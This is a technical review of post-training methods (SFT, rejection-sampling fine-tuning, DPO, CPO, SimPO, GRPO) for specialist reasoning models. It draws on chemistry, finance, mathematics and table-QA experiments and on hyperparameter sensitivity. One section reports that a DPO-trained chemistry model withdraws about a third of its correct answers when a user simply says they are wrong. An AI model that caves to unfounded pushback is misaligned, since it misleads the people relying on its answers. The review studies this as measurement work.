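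Results for preference training conflict. DPO sharpened the model in *Learning from Saturated Data* (2026), beating SFT on correct answers by 4.8% at pass@1 but trailing it by 11% at pass@8. *Progress or Regress?* (2024) reports the same trade-off in a 70-billion-parameter Llama model, whose solutions became less varied as accuracy rose over repeated rounds of SFT and DPO. But in *Self-Training with Direct Preference Optimization Improves Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2024), a DPO step barely changed pass@1 and clearly raised pass@10 for Flan-T5-Large, a much smaller and older model.

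### Resonance, stage by stage

Aneesh and colleagues at Stanford University published their chemistry models, called Resonance, in October 2026 and tested them on 5,000 reactions from US patents. The three training stages were SFT on Kimi K3's explanations, RFT with eight samples for each of the 40,000 training reactions, and preference training with sixteen per reaction.

The preference stage used DPO with an added likelihood term and kept the checkpoint from the end of RFT as a frozen reference model. Resonance therefore does not test CPO or SimPO, which use no reference model. The likelihood term was also weak: with β = 0.1, a likelihood weight of 0.2 and the likelihood loss averaged over tokens, its gradient on a 500-token trace starts at less than a hundredth of DPO's.

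| Training | 8B model | 27B model |
|---|---|---|
| None beyond the original model | 1.2% | 26.3% |
| SFT on Kimi K3's traces | 31.0% | 79.0% |
| SFT, then RFT | 38.9% | 79.3% |
| SFT, then RFT, then DPO | 42.8% | 79.6% |
| SFT, then DPO without RFT | 37.1% | 78.8% |

For the 8B model, the two later stages added 11.8 points. Skipping RFT reduced that gain by 5.7 points. A shortage of pairs cannot explain the loss, because the SFT model yielded only 7% fewer pairs than the RFT model. RFT without DPO did slightly better than DPO without RFT. No run replaced DPO with a second round of RFT, so some of the 3.9 points DPO added may come from fresh samples rather than from the wrong answers in its pairs.

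The DPO gain also depends on the lenient scoring rule, which accepts an answer even if the model never formally ended its reasoning. That happened in 10.5% of responses after RFT and 18.5% after DPO. Under the stricter rule, the RFT gain remains 8.3 points, but the DPO gain falls to 0.4 points (p = 0.58). A chemist reading the output would still find the answers the stricter rule rejects, but software that discards everything before the end of the reasoning would lose them.

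The 27B model gained nothing measurable from either late stage. RFT changed its answers, but 181 test reactions went from wrong to right and 164 from right to wrong. The large gain came earlier, when SFT raised its accuracy from 26.3% to 79.0%, far above the 57.4% that Kimi K3 scores when it cannot see the product. Part of that gain came from making existing knowledge usable, since the original model finished its reasoning within the token limit only 41% of the time but was right on 54% of the reactions it finished.

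Aneesh and colleagues trained each configuration once, on one task. Their significance tests account for chance in the choice of test reactions and in sampling, but not for variation between training runs. They also scored an earlier RFT recipe for the 27B model on the test set before choosing the final one. This hardly matters with gains this small.

### How much of the gain was new

The researchers sampled the 8B model nine times on every test reaction to distinguish gains in reliability from new answers. The single-answer figures differ slightly from those above because they come from separate samples.

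| 8B model after | One answer | Vote over nine | At least one of nine correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 28.7% | 46.1% | 63.8% |
| RFT | 38.9% | 51.7% | 67.4% |
| DPO | 41.6% | 54.0% | 67.9% |

Late training raised single-answer accuracy by 12.9 points but pass@9 by only 4.1. A vote over nine answers from the SFT model, which had never trained on its own output, beat one answer from the finished model by 4.5 points. Among reactions that the model solved at least once in nine attempts, its first answer was right 45% of the time after SFT and 61% after DPO. If pass@9 had not changed, this improvement alone would have produced about four-fifths of the gain in single-answer accuracy, raising it to 39.1%. DPO came closest to improving only the reliability of known answers, adding 2.7 points to single-answer accuracy and 0.5 to pass@9.

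The results by reaction class also support this view. Neither the SFT model nor the finished model correctly predicted any of the 103 test reactions that form a heterocycle, a ring containing an atom other than carbon. Pass@9 in that class never exceeded 1.9%. The 27B model reached 42.7% on it after SFT on the same explanations, so the explanations were good enough to learn from. The 8B model had almost no correct answers of its own for late training to reinforce.

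The claim that late training only makes known answers more reliable is still too strong. Majority-vote accuracy rose to 54%, but it would have stayed near 46% if training had only made the model favour its existing top answers more strongly. Some of the rise may come from less noise in the vote, since nine samples identify the model's top answer more reliably when its answers vary less. The rest means that a correct product replaced a wrong one as the top answer on some reactions the model had not trained on. The answer key probably caused this change, since self-scoring alone has no reliable way to produce it.

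Nine attempts are also too few to determine which reactions the model can solve. A reaction that it gets right once in 200 attempts has a 96% chance of counting as unsolved. The 4.1-point rise in pass@9 could therefore come from new chemistry or from giving rare correct answers more often. With hundreds of samples per reaction, as in the test by Yue and colleagues, the SFT model might catch up completely.

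### Predicting whether the last stage will help

Results from the two models suggest checking a model's accuracy on the training questions after SFT, which takes little compute, before running the last stage. After SFT, the 8B model was right on 16.6% of its samples on the training reactions and the 27B model on 85.8%. Aneesh and colleagues conclude that the later stages are worth running only if a model still gets many of the training questions wrong at that point.

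The gap between pass@k and single-attempt accuracy is a better candidate measure than failure alone, because the original 8B model failed almost everywhere and had nothing to learn from. The gap is small both for a model that always fails and for one that always succeeds. *Learning from the Gap Between Pass@K and Pass@1* (2026) uses it to decide which verified answers should fill a fixed training budget. On the training reactions, with eight samples, the gap was 35 points for the 8B model and 11 for the 27B.

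Both measures rank the two models correctly, but the gap overestimates the 27B model's gain. If the benefit were proportional to the gap, that model should have gained about four points, but it gained 0.6. This was even though the researchers weighted its RFT data towards the 12,695 reactions that it solved in some attempts and not in others, and supplied the recorded product for 1,108 that it never solved. One possible reason for the shortfall is that the model remembered answers from SFT, which had used the same 40,000 reactions. It did better on them than on the test set, even though the settings for the training samples were less favourable. A set of questions held back from SFT would give a fairer measurement.

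Two models that differ in size, pretraining and RFT recipe are not enough to establish a rule. The test is a sensible first check, and a developer who finds few questions with mixed results can stop there and save the money. A high score alone is a weaker reason to stop. Citrus already answered 84.1% of its medical exam correctly before its last stage and still gained 4.8 points, although its developers had selected hard training questions.

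### Reliable until someone objects

A sharper model repeats the same answer more often, but it may not stand by a correct answer when challenged. In another experiment, the researchers sent the 8B model a second message after its first answer, whether or not that answer was right. One version said the answer was wrong but included no chemistry, so an ideal model would have ignored it. Compared with a neutral request to review the answer, this message lowered accuracy by 3.7 points after SFT, 4.1 after RFT and 9.2 after DPO.

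| Share of first answers | SFT | RFT | DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct, then wrong in a fresh attempt | 41.8% | 28.0% | 25.1% |
| Correct, then wrong after a neutral review | 5.7% | 3.2% | 3.6% |
| Correct, then wrong after "your answer is incorrect" | 31.0% | 21.5% | 32.3% |
| Wrong, then correct after "your answer is incorrect" | 6.3% | 6.0% | 6.4% |

The increase in accuracy loss from 3.7 to 9.2 points exaggerates how much the model's behaviour changed. Under this pressure, the SFT model dropped 31.0% of its correct answers and the finished model dropped 32.3%. The finished model is more accurate, so it has more correct answers to lose and fewer wrong ones to repair. A model with the finished model's accuracy and the SFT model's rates of change would lose about 7.6 points, so higher accuracy explains about 70% of the increase. Aneesh and colleagues rightly say that it is not the whole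 explanation.

RFT, the stage just before DPO, had cut the share of correct answers the model abandoned under pressure to 21.5%. DPO undid that improvement, although the model became slightly more consistent across fresh attempts. When a chemist questions a correct prediction, the finished model withdraws it nearly one time in three. No one knows why DPO had this effect, and a second training run might not reproduce it.

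### What reliability is worth

Even if the last stage teaches a model nothing new, it can still be useful, because people usually take a model's first answer and have no answer key for picking the best of nine. Voting is an alternative, but it needs answers that a program can match exactly, such as molecules or exam options. Two pieces of medical advice seldom use the same words, so for open-ended questions the model itself has to be reliable.

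Where voting works, the choice between it and further training depends on the number of questions. Voting over three answers from the finished 8B model scores 46.9%, about the same as voting over nine from the SFT model, so the last two stages save six samples per question. Those stages took about 79 GPU-hours, including the sampling for their training data. At the researchers' sampling speed, the same hours would produce some six million answers, so the training breaks even at roughly a million questions. A laboratory with a few thousand reactions to predict would do better to skip that training and vote.

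Reliability matters more when one prediction feeds the next. If errors were independent, the SFT model would correctly predict all three reactions in a short synthesis 2.4% of the time and the finished model 7.2%, three times as often. Over longer chains, greater reliability becomes harder to distinguish from new ability. A model that gets each of ten steps right half the time completes the chain about once in a thousand attempts. If training raises each step to 90%, the model succeeds 35% of the time, and an observer who sees only the final answers would say it had learned to solve a new kind of problem. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) argues similarly that reinforcement learning creates new abilities by improving a model's performance on sub-tasks it can already solve.

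## Do wrong answers add anything, and does online reinforcement learning do better?

Unlike RFT, online reinforcement learning keeps sampling new answers during training and usually learns from the wrong ones as well. Xiong, Yao and colleagues (2025), in *A Minimalist Approach to LLM Reasoning*, separated the effects of these two differences by running RFT online. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B and Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct on problems from a collection of about 860,000. In each iteration, the current model wrote four answers to each of 1,024 problems, and a verifier checked them.

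RAFT, the simplest method tested, is this online form of RFT. RAFT++ also learns only from correct answers, but it corrects for samples going slightly out of date when the model takes more than one step on each batch. It weights each token by the ratio of its current probability to its probability at sampling, and stops raising the token's probability once that ratio passes a limit, normally 1.2. GRPO applies the same correction and also gives wrong answers a negative weight. The table shows average accuracy on three mathematics tests, with 16 sampled answers per problem.

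| Training | Uses wrong answers | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Llama-3.2-3B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None beyond the original model | – | 23.6% | 13.1% |
| RAFT | No | 52.3% | 25.9% |
| RAFT++ | No | 56.1% | 27.6% |
| GRPO | Yes | 56.3% | 28.4% |
| PPO | Yes | 52.5% | 26.9% |
| DPO, repeated with new samples | Yes | 48.8% | – |

GRPO's lead over RAFT++ is 0.2 points on one model and 0.8 on the other, and a second training run could easily reverse it. For Qwen, correcting for outdated samples added 3.8 points, far more than training on wrong answers did. Repeated DPO, which trains on pairs of right and wrong answers, still finished 3.5 points behind plain RAFT, although it ran on different code.

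### A fast start and an early plateau

RAFT++ improved faster than GRPO for roughly the first 100 iterations, then slowed, and GRPO overtook it. Over the same period, the entropy of the RAFT++ model, a measure of how widely it spreads its probability over possible next tokens, fell much faster than GRPO's. Xiong and colleagues attribute the slowdown to this drop, because a model that writes nearly the same answer every time finds few new solutions to learn from.

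A small example shows why the entropy falls. Suppose three of the four answers to a question are correct. RAFT++ raises the probability of those three, and the increase must come from everything the model did not sample, including correct solutions by other methods. GRPO subtracts the average reward and divides by the standard deviation, which gives each correct answer a weight of 0.58 and the wrong one −1.73. The wrong answer therefore gets half of the total absolute weight, and lowering its probability frees some that can go to correct solutions the four samples missed. If all four answers are correct, GRPO gives them a weight of zero, while RAFT++ still raises the probability of all four. Such questions become more common as the model improves, so RAFT++ probably spends more and more of its training reinforcing solutions the model already has.

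The limit on each token's growth makes this worse. Within one batch, a token with a probability of 1% can rise only to about 1.2% before the update stops raising it, while a token at 90% never reaches the limit. When Xiong and colleagues raised the limit from 1.2 to 1.28 for Llama, entropy stayed higher and RAFT++ improved in the later stages of training. Wrong answers help to preserve variety, but raising the limit also helps.

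DPO may follow a similar timetable. *Understanding Negative Learning in Large Language Model Fine-tuning* (2025) separately measures the updates from chosen and rejected answers during a DPO run on the small model Qwen3-1.7B. Early in training, the updates from chosen answers pointed towards the finished model's answers. The updates from rejected answers began to do so only between steps 120 and 150. A developer who compares RFT with preference training after a short run could therefore miss much of what the wrong answers contribute.

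### Questions with no correct answer

Xiong and colleagues also tested which wrong answers matter. They started from Reinforce, the basic policy-gradient method, with a reward of +1 for a correct answer and −1 for a wrong one. If all four answers to a question are wrong, this method makes all four less likely without showing the model a better answer. Removing such questions improved Llama's training reward more than any other single change. Removing questions with four correct answers had little effect, as did dividing rewards by their standard deviation. They conclude that GRPO's main advantage over Reinforce is that it ignores questions whose answers are all wrong.

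However, one run in the same paper subtracted each question's average reward, which also gives these questions a weight of zero. That change alone did not improve the reward, and it moved the model further from its starting point. The benefit must therefore depend partly on something else, perhaps on how much weight the remaining answers get.

This matters little for the offline last stage because preference pairs already exclude these questions, so DPO's weak result in the table must have another cause.

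### Fixed samples against fresh ones

RAFT++ draws new answers in every iteration, whereas most specialist developers who use RFT draw them once or a few times. *Is it RL or Data?* compares GRPO with this offline kind of RFT under unusually strict controls. The task is to take a range of whole numbers, apply several filters and transformations, and work out a count, sum or median. Both methods trained Qwen3-4B-Base on the same questions with the same verifier. GRPO drew 19,200 answers over 300 steps, eight per question at a time. RFT drew 192 per question at the start, the same total for 100 questions. RFT had the advantage of tuning, with nine combinations of settings tried for each set of questions, while GRPO used one recipe from earlier work. The figures are averages of three training runs. Before training, the model scored 67.3%.

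| Training questions | RFT | GRPO |
|---|---|---|
| 100 easy | 65.9% | 74.3% |
| 100 of mixed difficulty | 69.6% | 78.8% |
| The 73 mixed questions with both right and wrong samples | 66.9% | 77.8% |

GRPO scored 8 to 11 points higher. Its answers were also longer, and more of them hit the length limit and counted as wrong, so the table, if anything, understates its lead. Better formatting alone does not explain the gain, because the format-only control run scored 63.7%, below the original model. Most of the gain came on the hardest third of the test, where the original model scored 29.0%, the RFT models between 23% and 30%, and GRPO trained on mixed questions 58.0%. Only 595 of the 7,961 correct answers that RFT learned from in the mixed set were to hard questions.

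In another run, RFT on the 73 questions had three rounds, each with new samples, and accuracy rose from 66.9% to 70.1%. This closes about 30% of the gap with GRPO. GRPO's remaining 7.7-point lead could exist because it used the wrong answers or because it refreshed its samples 300 times instead of three. The study did not run RAFT++, which would have separated these two explanations. Fresh samples are the more likely one, since RAFT++ nearly matched GRPO on mathematics, though the tasks and models differ.

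Lu, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Generalization of RLVR Using Causal Reasoning as a Testbed*, found a similar gap on a more demanding task. Each question describes ten binary variables, the links between them and the relevant probabilities, and asks for the distribution of one variable. Association questions ask for this distribution given an observed value of another variable, intervention questions ask for it after someone sets another variable to a chosen value, and counterfactual questions ask what it would have been under a different setting, given what someone observed. The researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct separately on 8,000 questions of each type. For RFT, they drew 32 traces per question and kept the correct ones.

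| Training | Intervention | Association | Counterfactual |
|---|---|---|---|
| None beyond the original model | 51.0% | 18.6% | 7.3% |
| SFT on answers without reasoning | 58.2% | 40.4% | 15.3% |
| RFT | 75.8% | 40.4% | 10.3% |
| GRPO | 90.4% | 57.4% | 13.6% |

On easy intervention questions, RFT reached 96.6% accuracy and GRPO 99.9%. On the hard ones, RFT raised accuracy only from 16.1% to 21.6%, while GRPO reached 58.6%. Neither method improved accuracy much on counterfactual questions, which the original model almost never solved. Lu and colleagues read the traces for these questions and saw no attempt at a correct method, before or after reinforcement learning.

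The comparison favours GRPO, which sampled 1.92 million answers (32 for each of eight questions at each of 7,500 steps), while RFT sampled 256,000. Some of the 17-point gap on association questions may come from this 7.5-fold difference. GRPO's samples were also fresh and included wrong answers, so this experiment can't separate the effects of more sampling, fresh samples and wrong answers.

### The step at which an answer goes wrong

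*Dissecting Long-Chain-of-Thought Reasoning Models* (2025) sets out two opposing conjectures about wrong answers. One is that ruling out a single wrong solution may teach a model very little, because a hard problem has far more wrong solutions than right ones. The other, suggested by work on human preferences, is that making bad answers less likely concentrates probability on good ones faster than imitating good ones does.

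An earlier experiment helps to reconcile them, because it found that most of a wrong answer's value for training comes from one step. Setlur, Garg and colleagues (2024), in *RL on Incorrect Synthetic Data Scales the Efficiency of LLM Math Reasoning*, trained 7-billion-parameter models on mathematics problems and solutions written by GPT-4 and Gemini 1.5 Pro. RFT on the model's own correct solutions worked as well as SFT on twice as much data from those larger models. But some solutions with correct final answers contained wrong or irrelevant steps, and adding more solutions per problem could then make the model worse. Models trained with ordinary DPO, which contrasts whole solutions, hardly improved as the number of problems grew.

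What worked was to find the step from which the model could no longer recover. One can express the value of a step as the change it makes to the chance of success:

$$A_t = V(x, y_{1:t}) - V(x, y_{1:t-1})$$

Here V is the chance that a completion from that point reaches the correct answer, and y₁:ₜ is the trace up to step t. Suppose the model answers the gout question correctly 37.5% of the time from the start and 60% of the time once it has diagnosed gout and identified uric acid as the problem. If it then writes that losartan raises uric acid, the chance drops to 5%. The good opening adds 22.5 percentage points and the false claim subtracts 55. RFT discards the whole trace. A loss on whole answers makes the false claim less likely, but also any sound step that the chosen answer does not share.

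Setlur and colleagues sampled completions to locate the fatal step in a wrong solution, cut the solution off just after it, and used the shortened version as the rejected answer in DPO. They prove that, under their assumptions, this amounts to reinforcement learning that weights each step by its value. The method matched SFT on eight times as much data. This is a modest gain, because extra data reduced SFT errors slowly. They estimate that errors fall in proportion to D^−0.15 on grade-school problems and D^−0.05 on competition problems, where D is the amount of data. Eight times the data would then remove about 27% of errors on grade-school problems and 10% on competition problems. Finding the fatal step also takes many extra samples. Pairing a correct trace with a near miss approximates the method with fewer samples, since a near miss shares more sound steps with the correct trace than other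 wrong solutions do.

### Whose mistakes go into the pairs

A specialist model can learn from its own wrong answers or from another model's. Cai, Liu and colleagues at Amazon compared the two in *Efficient Post-Training for Industry-Specialized Reasoning in Small Language Models* (2025), using FinQA, a set of questions that require calculations from company reports. SFT on correct traces from DeepSeek-R1 raised Qwen3-4B's accuracy from 71.0% to 75.0%. They then ran DPO on the fine-tuned model with four sets of pairs, using the same settings each time. A language model judged which answers were correct.

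| Source of the pairs | Number of pairs | Accuracy after DPO |
|---|---|---|
| Correct from R1, wrong from a 1.5B model | 23,929 | 69.7% |
| Both from R1, or both from the 1.5B model | 96,191 | 75.1% |
| As above, hardest quarter of questions only | 15,088 | 75.5% |
| Both from the model in training | 19,450 | 78.6% |

Pairs of the student's own answers gave by far the largest gain, with 42 more correct answers than SFT on the 1,147 test questions. Pairs from R1 and the 1.5B model made the student worse. In those pairs, all the correct answers came from one model and all the wrong ones from the other, so the student could lower its loss by telling their styles apart, without learning anything about finance. Style is a much weaker clue when both answers come from the student.

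But this is evidence about which model's answers to use. It doesn't show whether the wrong ones are necessary, because Cai and colleagues did not run SFT on the student's own correct answers. The source of correct answers also mattered a great deal, since SFT on correct traces from the 1.5B model lowered accuracy to 60.2%. Cai and colleagues also compare their result with published finance models that used GRPO, which scored 73.0% to 76.0%. Those models started from different base models, so the comparison is weak evidence about online training.

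Multi-table question answering, which requires combining facts from several database tables, is an apparent counterexample because mistakes from an outside model helped there. In *Synthetic Contrastive Reasoning for Multi-Table Q&A*, Singh, Su and Howard (2026) had GPT-4o write the correct traces and Gemini 2.0 Flash write the wrong ones, which gave 1,920 pairs. They trained three models and averaged their accuracy over four test sets.

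| Training | Qwen3-14B | Mistral-8B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT on answers without traces | 25.0% | 23.5% | 23.3% |
| SFT on correct traces | 30.5% | 23.8% | 28.8% |
| SFT on correct traces, then DPO | 16.8% | 26.3% | 21.8% |
| SFT on correct traces, then CPO | 41.3% | 34.3% | 33.0% |

In an ablation, pairs with correct and wrong traces from different models worked better than pairs from a single model, the reverse of the FinQA result. This may be because of how the wrong traces were made. Gemini was shown the correct trace and told to write a plausible version with an error, in the same layout, whereas in FinQA the 1.5B model wrote its wrong answers independently. An edited copy differs from the correct trace mainly in the error, so the training contrast falls mainly there, even though another model introduced the error. Nobody has tried using the student models' own mistakes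 on this task.

CPO's gain over SFT, between 4 and 11 points, is the best evidence for CPO in a specialist field. However, CPO started from the finished SFT model and trained for two more passes, with a likelihood term on the same correct traces, so it had more training on them than SFT alone. After ten passes of SFT, two more would probably not have added ten points, but Singh, Su and Howard did not test this. On the test set closest to the training questions, Qwen scored 50.0% after CPO with all the pairs but only 31.5% with three-quarters of them, slightly below the 32.0% it had reached with SFT on traces. Such a large jump from the last 480 pairs suggests that the outcome varies a lot from run to run.

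The difference between CPO and DPO is also hard to interpret. Both started from the same checkpoint and used the same pairs, but only the CPO loss included a likelihood term. That term accounted for most of CPO's advantage in translation. It may have done so here too, in which case dropping the reference model would have contributed little.

Wrong answers chosen at random are less useful. The clinical experiments in *Ontology Concept Overlap as a Training Signal* (2026) used wrong options drawn at random from MedQA questions as the rejected answers. DPO on these pairs scored 60% with Phi-3-mini and 63% with Qwen2.5-7B, which is 8 and 14 points below SFT. With Llama-3.2-3B, which had the least medical knowledge, DPO beat SFT by 64% to 57%. The two stronger models probably would not have chosen most of the random options anyway, so training to make those options less likely had little benefit.

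### DPO on models that already write long traces

Many specialist models now start from a general model that already reasons for thousands of tokens, so a preference stage has less obvious room to improve them. *Exploring the Potential of Offline RL for Reasoning in LLMs* (Tian, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) tested a preference stage on DeepDistill-32B, which was distilled from DeepSeek-R1. The study used about 67,000 questions that R1 got right only some of the time, and took both the best and the worst answers from R1's output. Correct answers averaged about 25,000 characters and wrong ones about 23,000.

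They compared ordinary DPO with LD-DPO, a version that gives less weight (here 0.3) to tokens beyond the shorter answer's length.

| Test | Before | DPO | LD-DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Competition mathematics (AIME 2024) | 75.8% | 78.5% | 77.5% |
| Graduate-level science (GPQA-Diamond) | 66.3% | 65.7% | 66.3% |
| Programming (LiveCodeBench) | 64.2% | 64.2% | 67.1% |
| Following instructions (IFEval) | 72.8% | 59.7% | 74.5% |
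| General requests (Arena-Hard) | 78.9% | 86.4% | 89.0% |

LD-DPO raised the average by 3.3 points, but more than 60% of that came from Arena-Hard, where a language model judges the replies. On the other four tests the average gain was a modest 1.6 points, and the score on science, the closest of these tests to specialist work, did not change. Ordinary DPO lowered the overall average because the model became much worse at following instructions. It also made answers 25% longer, compared with 19% for LD-DPO. Tian and colleagues did not run SFT on the chosen answers, so the gain may not depend on the wrong answers. They describe LD-DPO as comparable to complex online methods, but they did not test online training.

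### How much online training costs

Offline pairs are appealing partly because training on them takes less compute than online reinforcement learning. In *Enhancing LLM Reasoning with Iterative DPO*, Tu, Lin and colleagues (2025) ran six rounds of DPO on Qwen2.5-Math-7B with 8,000 competition problems, sampling new answers before each round. They raised the sampling temperature from 0.7 to 1.2 over the six rounds to keep the answers varied once progress had slowed. They compared the resulting model with two others trained on the same problems with online reinforcement learning.

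| Training | Average of five tests | Average of the three larger tests | Hardware and time |
|---|---|---|---|
| None beyond the original model | 32.0% | 35.3% | – |
| Six rounds of DPO | 48.2% | 49.0% | 4 A800 GPUs, under 1 day |
| SimpleRL-Zero | 48.8% | 49.4% | 32 H100 GPUs, 1.5 days |
| PURE-VR | 47.7% | 52.8% | 8 A100 GPUs, 1 day |

DPO needed at most 4 GPU-days, compared with 8 for PURE-VR and 48 for SimpleRL-Zero, which also used faster GPUs. DPO could run on a single GPU in about three days. Sampling took roughly twice as long as training in each round.

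The claim that DPO matched online training is less certain than the saving. Two of the five tests have only 30 and 40 problems, so one problem in the smaller set moves the five-test average by 0.67 points, more than the gap between DPO and SimpleRL-Zero. On the three larger tests, PURE-VR leads DPO by 3.8 points. Xiong and colleagues used the same base model and the same three tests, and their repeated DPO scored 48.8%, almost identical to the DPO result here. Their GRPO run reached 56.3%. They had far more training problems and scored differently, but the comparison suggests that DPO matched online training partly because the online models in the comparison were not the strongest available.

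The benefit of DPO also depends on the base model. One round on pairs chosen using the answer key raised Qwen2.5-7B's average on four mathematics tests from 56.7% to 63.0%, but Llama-3.1-8B's only from 25.4% to 25.7%. Tu, Lin and colleagues think Qwen could already check and revise its own work, and that DPO reinforced this ability, which Llama lacked. They also concede that DPO explores too little for a model to keep improving over long training. Several rounds of DPO are a reasonable compromise for a specialist team with a few GPUs and a capable base model. The evidence for online training is stronger when a team needs the highest accuracy on hard questions.

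### An experiment that would settle it

No published study compares all these methods on one specialist task from the same starting point. Pang and colleagues' early results on grade-school mathematics support using wrong answers, but they came from a 2023 chat model and barely extended to competition problems.

Reaction prediction, where lucky guesses are rare, would suit a decisive test. Every method should start from the same SFT model, because skipping RFT before DPO lowered the smaller chemistry model's accuracy. The core of the design would be four runs that vary the two disputed ingredients separately:

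| | Correct answers only | Correct and wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| One fixed set of samples | RFT | DPO, CPO, SimPO and CPO-SimPO |
| New samples throughout training | RAFT++ | GRPO |

The top row needs one more control, SFT on exactly the chosen answers from the preference pairs. A comparison with ordinary RFT cannot isolate the effect of the rejected answers, because RFT usually keeps more answers than the pairs contain, and in different proportions. DPO and CPO would each need versions with and without the likelihood term.

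Methods that draw the same number of samples can use different amounts of compute. In *Is it RL or Data?*, RFT on the easy questions and GRPO each drew 19,200 answers, but RFT trained on 47 million tokens and GRPO on 12 million. A fair test would match the number of samples in one set of runs and total GPU-hours, including sampling, in another. It would also give every method the same number of tuning runs on questions kept out of the test set, because a weak result for SimPO might otherwise only reflect a poor choice of margin.

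Each method needs several training runs because many of the disputed differences are small. In that study, RFT's scores had a standard deviation of about 1.1 points between runs. With that variation, five or six runs per method would usually be enough to detect a two-point difference, but detecting a one-point difference would take about twenty. GRPO's scores on the easy questions varied by 3.9 points, so it would need many more runs. If each run cost as much as in the chemistry experiments, repeating them would be affordable for an 8-billion-parameter model but expensive for a much larger one.

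## How sensitive are CPO and SimPO to their settings?

SimPO needs no reference model, but it has one more setting than DPO, the margin γ. CPO-SimPO has two more, γ and the likelihood weight α. Bad settings can make a method look worse than it is, or ruin a model that was fine before its last training stage. Measurements so far suggest that the learning rate and the length of training matter most and the margin matters less. But most of these measurements come from chat models, and they cover SimPO much better than CPO.

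### What each setting does

The learning rate sets how far each update moves the model's parameters. These moves add up over training, so many small steps can move a model as far as a few large ones. Preference training uses very low rates. Meng and colleagues ran SFT at 2 × 10⁻⁵ but SimPO at rates between 3 × 10⁻⁷ and 10⁻⁶.

The other settings belong to the loss itself. Let Δ be the chosen answer's average log-probability per token minus the rejected answer's. SimPO's loss for a pair is then −log σ(βΔ − γ), and its slope shows how hard an update pushes to widen the gap:

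$$w(\Delta) = -\frac{d\mathcal{L}_{\text{SimPO}}}{d\Delta} = \beta\,\sigma(\gamma - \beta\Delta)$$

The push never exceeds β, and it falls to β/2 when Δ = γ/β. The margin therefore corresponds to a gap of γ/β in log-probability per token. At β = 2 and γ = 1 the gap is 0.5, which means the chosen answer's tokens must be about 1.65 (e^0.5) times as probable, on geometric average, as the rejected answer's. At Citrus's settings of β = 10 and γ = 5.4, the gap is 0.54.

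These two settings have almost the same target gap, but they train the model differently because β also controls how sharply the push weakens as the gap grows. The table gives the push at different gaps, and its last column uses values from an experiment on mathematics.

| Gap Δ | β = 2, γ = 1 | β = 10, γ = 5.4 | β = 10, γ = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 1.76 | 10.00 | 9.95 |
| 0 | 1.46 | 9.96 | 5.74 |
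| 0.5 | 1.00 | 5.99 | 0.09 |
| 1 | 0.54 | 0.10 | 0.0006 |

As the gap in average log-probability per token between the preferred and rejected responses grows from 0 to 1, the weight of a pair in SimPO's gradient falls to 37% of its starting value at β = 2 and γ = 1, but to 1% at β = 10 and γ = 5.4. The model therefore keeps learning from pairs it already separates well at the smaller β, while at the larger β nearly all of the training comes from pairs it still confuses.

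Raising β changes how much each pair counts relative to the others. The larger numbers in the β = 10 columns do not mean larger steps, because Meng and colleagues used Adam, an optimiser that divides each update by a running estimate of the gradient's size. Multiplying the whole loss by five therefore changes very little.

In CPO-SimPO, raising β without changing α also weakens the likelihood term relative to SimPO's, which a developer may not intend. If the likelihood term is an average over tokens, it pushes the chosen answer up with a constant strength of α. At α = 0.05 and a gap of zero between the chosen and rejected answers, that is 1/29 of SimPO's push for β = 2 and γ = 1, but only 1/200 for β = 10 and γ = 5.4. SimPO's push fades as the gap widens while the likelihood term's stays constant, so a run that starts as a contrast between right and wrong answers can turn into SFT on the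 right ones.

CPO's β has a different problem, in that its effect depends on answer length. CPO compares summed token log-probabilities, so for two answers of T tokens each, its preference term is −log σ(βTΔ), where Δ is the difference in their average log-probability per token. A β of 0.1 then acts like a SimPO β of 20 on answers of 200 tokens, and like one of 200 on answers of 2,000 tokens. On the longer answers, the preference term's gradient falls to about 1% of its starting size once the chosen answer's tokens are on average 2.5% more probable than the rejected answer's. After that, only the likelihood term has much effect. If the chosen answer is much longer than the rejected one, the pair can stay misranked throughout training, even with the preference term's gradient at full strength. A β that worked for single translated sentences may therefore be a poor choice for long reasoning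 traces.

### The learning rate

The clearest measurement of sensitivity comes from Meng and colleagues, who retrained Llama-3-8B-Instruct at lower learning rates after users reported that their released Llama-3 models had become worse at mathematics and general knowledge.

| Learning rate | AlpacaEval 2 (chat) | GSM8K | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 26.0% | 78.5% | 61.7% |
| 4 × 10⁻⁷ | 38.8% | 77.9% | 62.6% |
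| 5 × 10⁻⁷ | 44.6% | 77.0% | 62.3% |
| 10⁻⁶ (released model) | 53.7% | 57.4% | 54.9% |

Doubling the learning rate from 5 × 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ raised the chat score by nine points but lowered the grade-school mathematics score by nearly 20. Choosing the rate by chat score alone would therefore have meant using the most damaging one.

The researchers trained Google's Gemma-2-9B in the same way, but it behaved differently. At learning rates from 6 × 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶, its chat score stayed between 71.0% and 72.4% and its GSM8K score never fell below the original 87.4%. Meng and colleagues do not know why the two models differ. Wang and colleagues also found a difference between base models, as the Llama version of Citrus needed a lower rate than the Qwen version. The fact that a rate was safe for one base model is therefore weak evidence that it will be safe for another.

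The pairs in these experiments were chat answers, which might explain why mathematics suffered. But a high learning rate can do the same damage when the pairs are solutions to mathematics problems. Dokmeci, Wu and colleagues (2025) trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on such pairs in *Data Diversification Methods In Alignment Enhance Math Performance In LLMs*, using several losses, including Odds Ratio Preference Optimization (ORPO). ORPO has no reference model, and its loss is the SFT loss on the chosen answer plus a term that contrasts the two answers. At 8 × 10⁻⁶, the rate that ORPO's developers recommended, GSM8K accuracy fell from 76.1% to 45.6%. At 2 × 10⁻⁶ it was 68.4%, and at 7 × 10⁻⁷ it was 76.9%, slightly above the original model.

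Accuracy on the harder MATH problems stayed between 46.4% and 48.2% at all three learning rates, so the GSM8K drop was not simply a general loss of mathematical ability, and its cause is unclear. ORPO is the method in the study most similar to CPO, since both combine a contrast with a likelihood term. ORPO's likelihood term evidently did not prevent the damage from steps that were too large.

### β, the margin and the choice of pairs

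For SimPO, Meng and colleagues tried two values of β (2.0 and 2.5), six values of γ from 0.3 to 1.6, and four learning rates. They later added a run with β = 10. These are the settings they chose.

| Starting model | β | γ | γ/β | Learning rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-Base | 2.0 | 1.6 | 0.80 | 3 × 10⁻⁷ |
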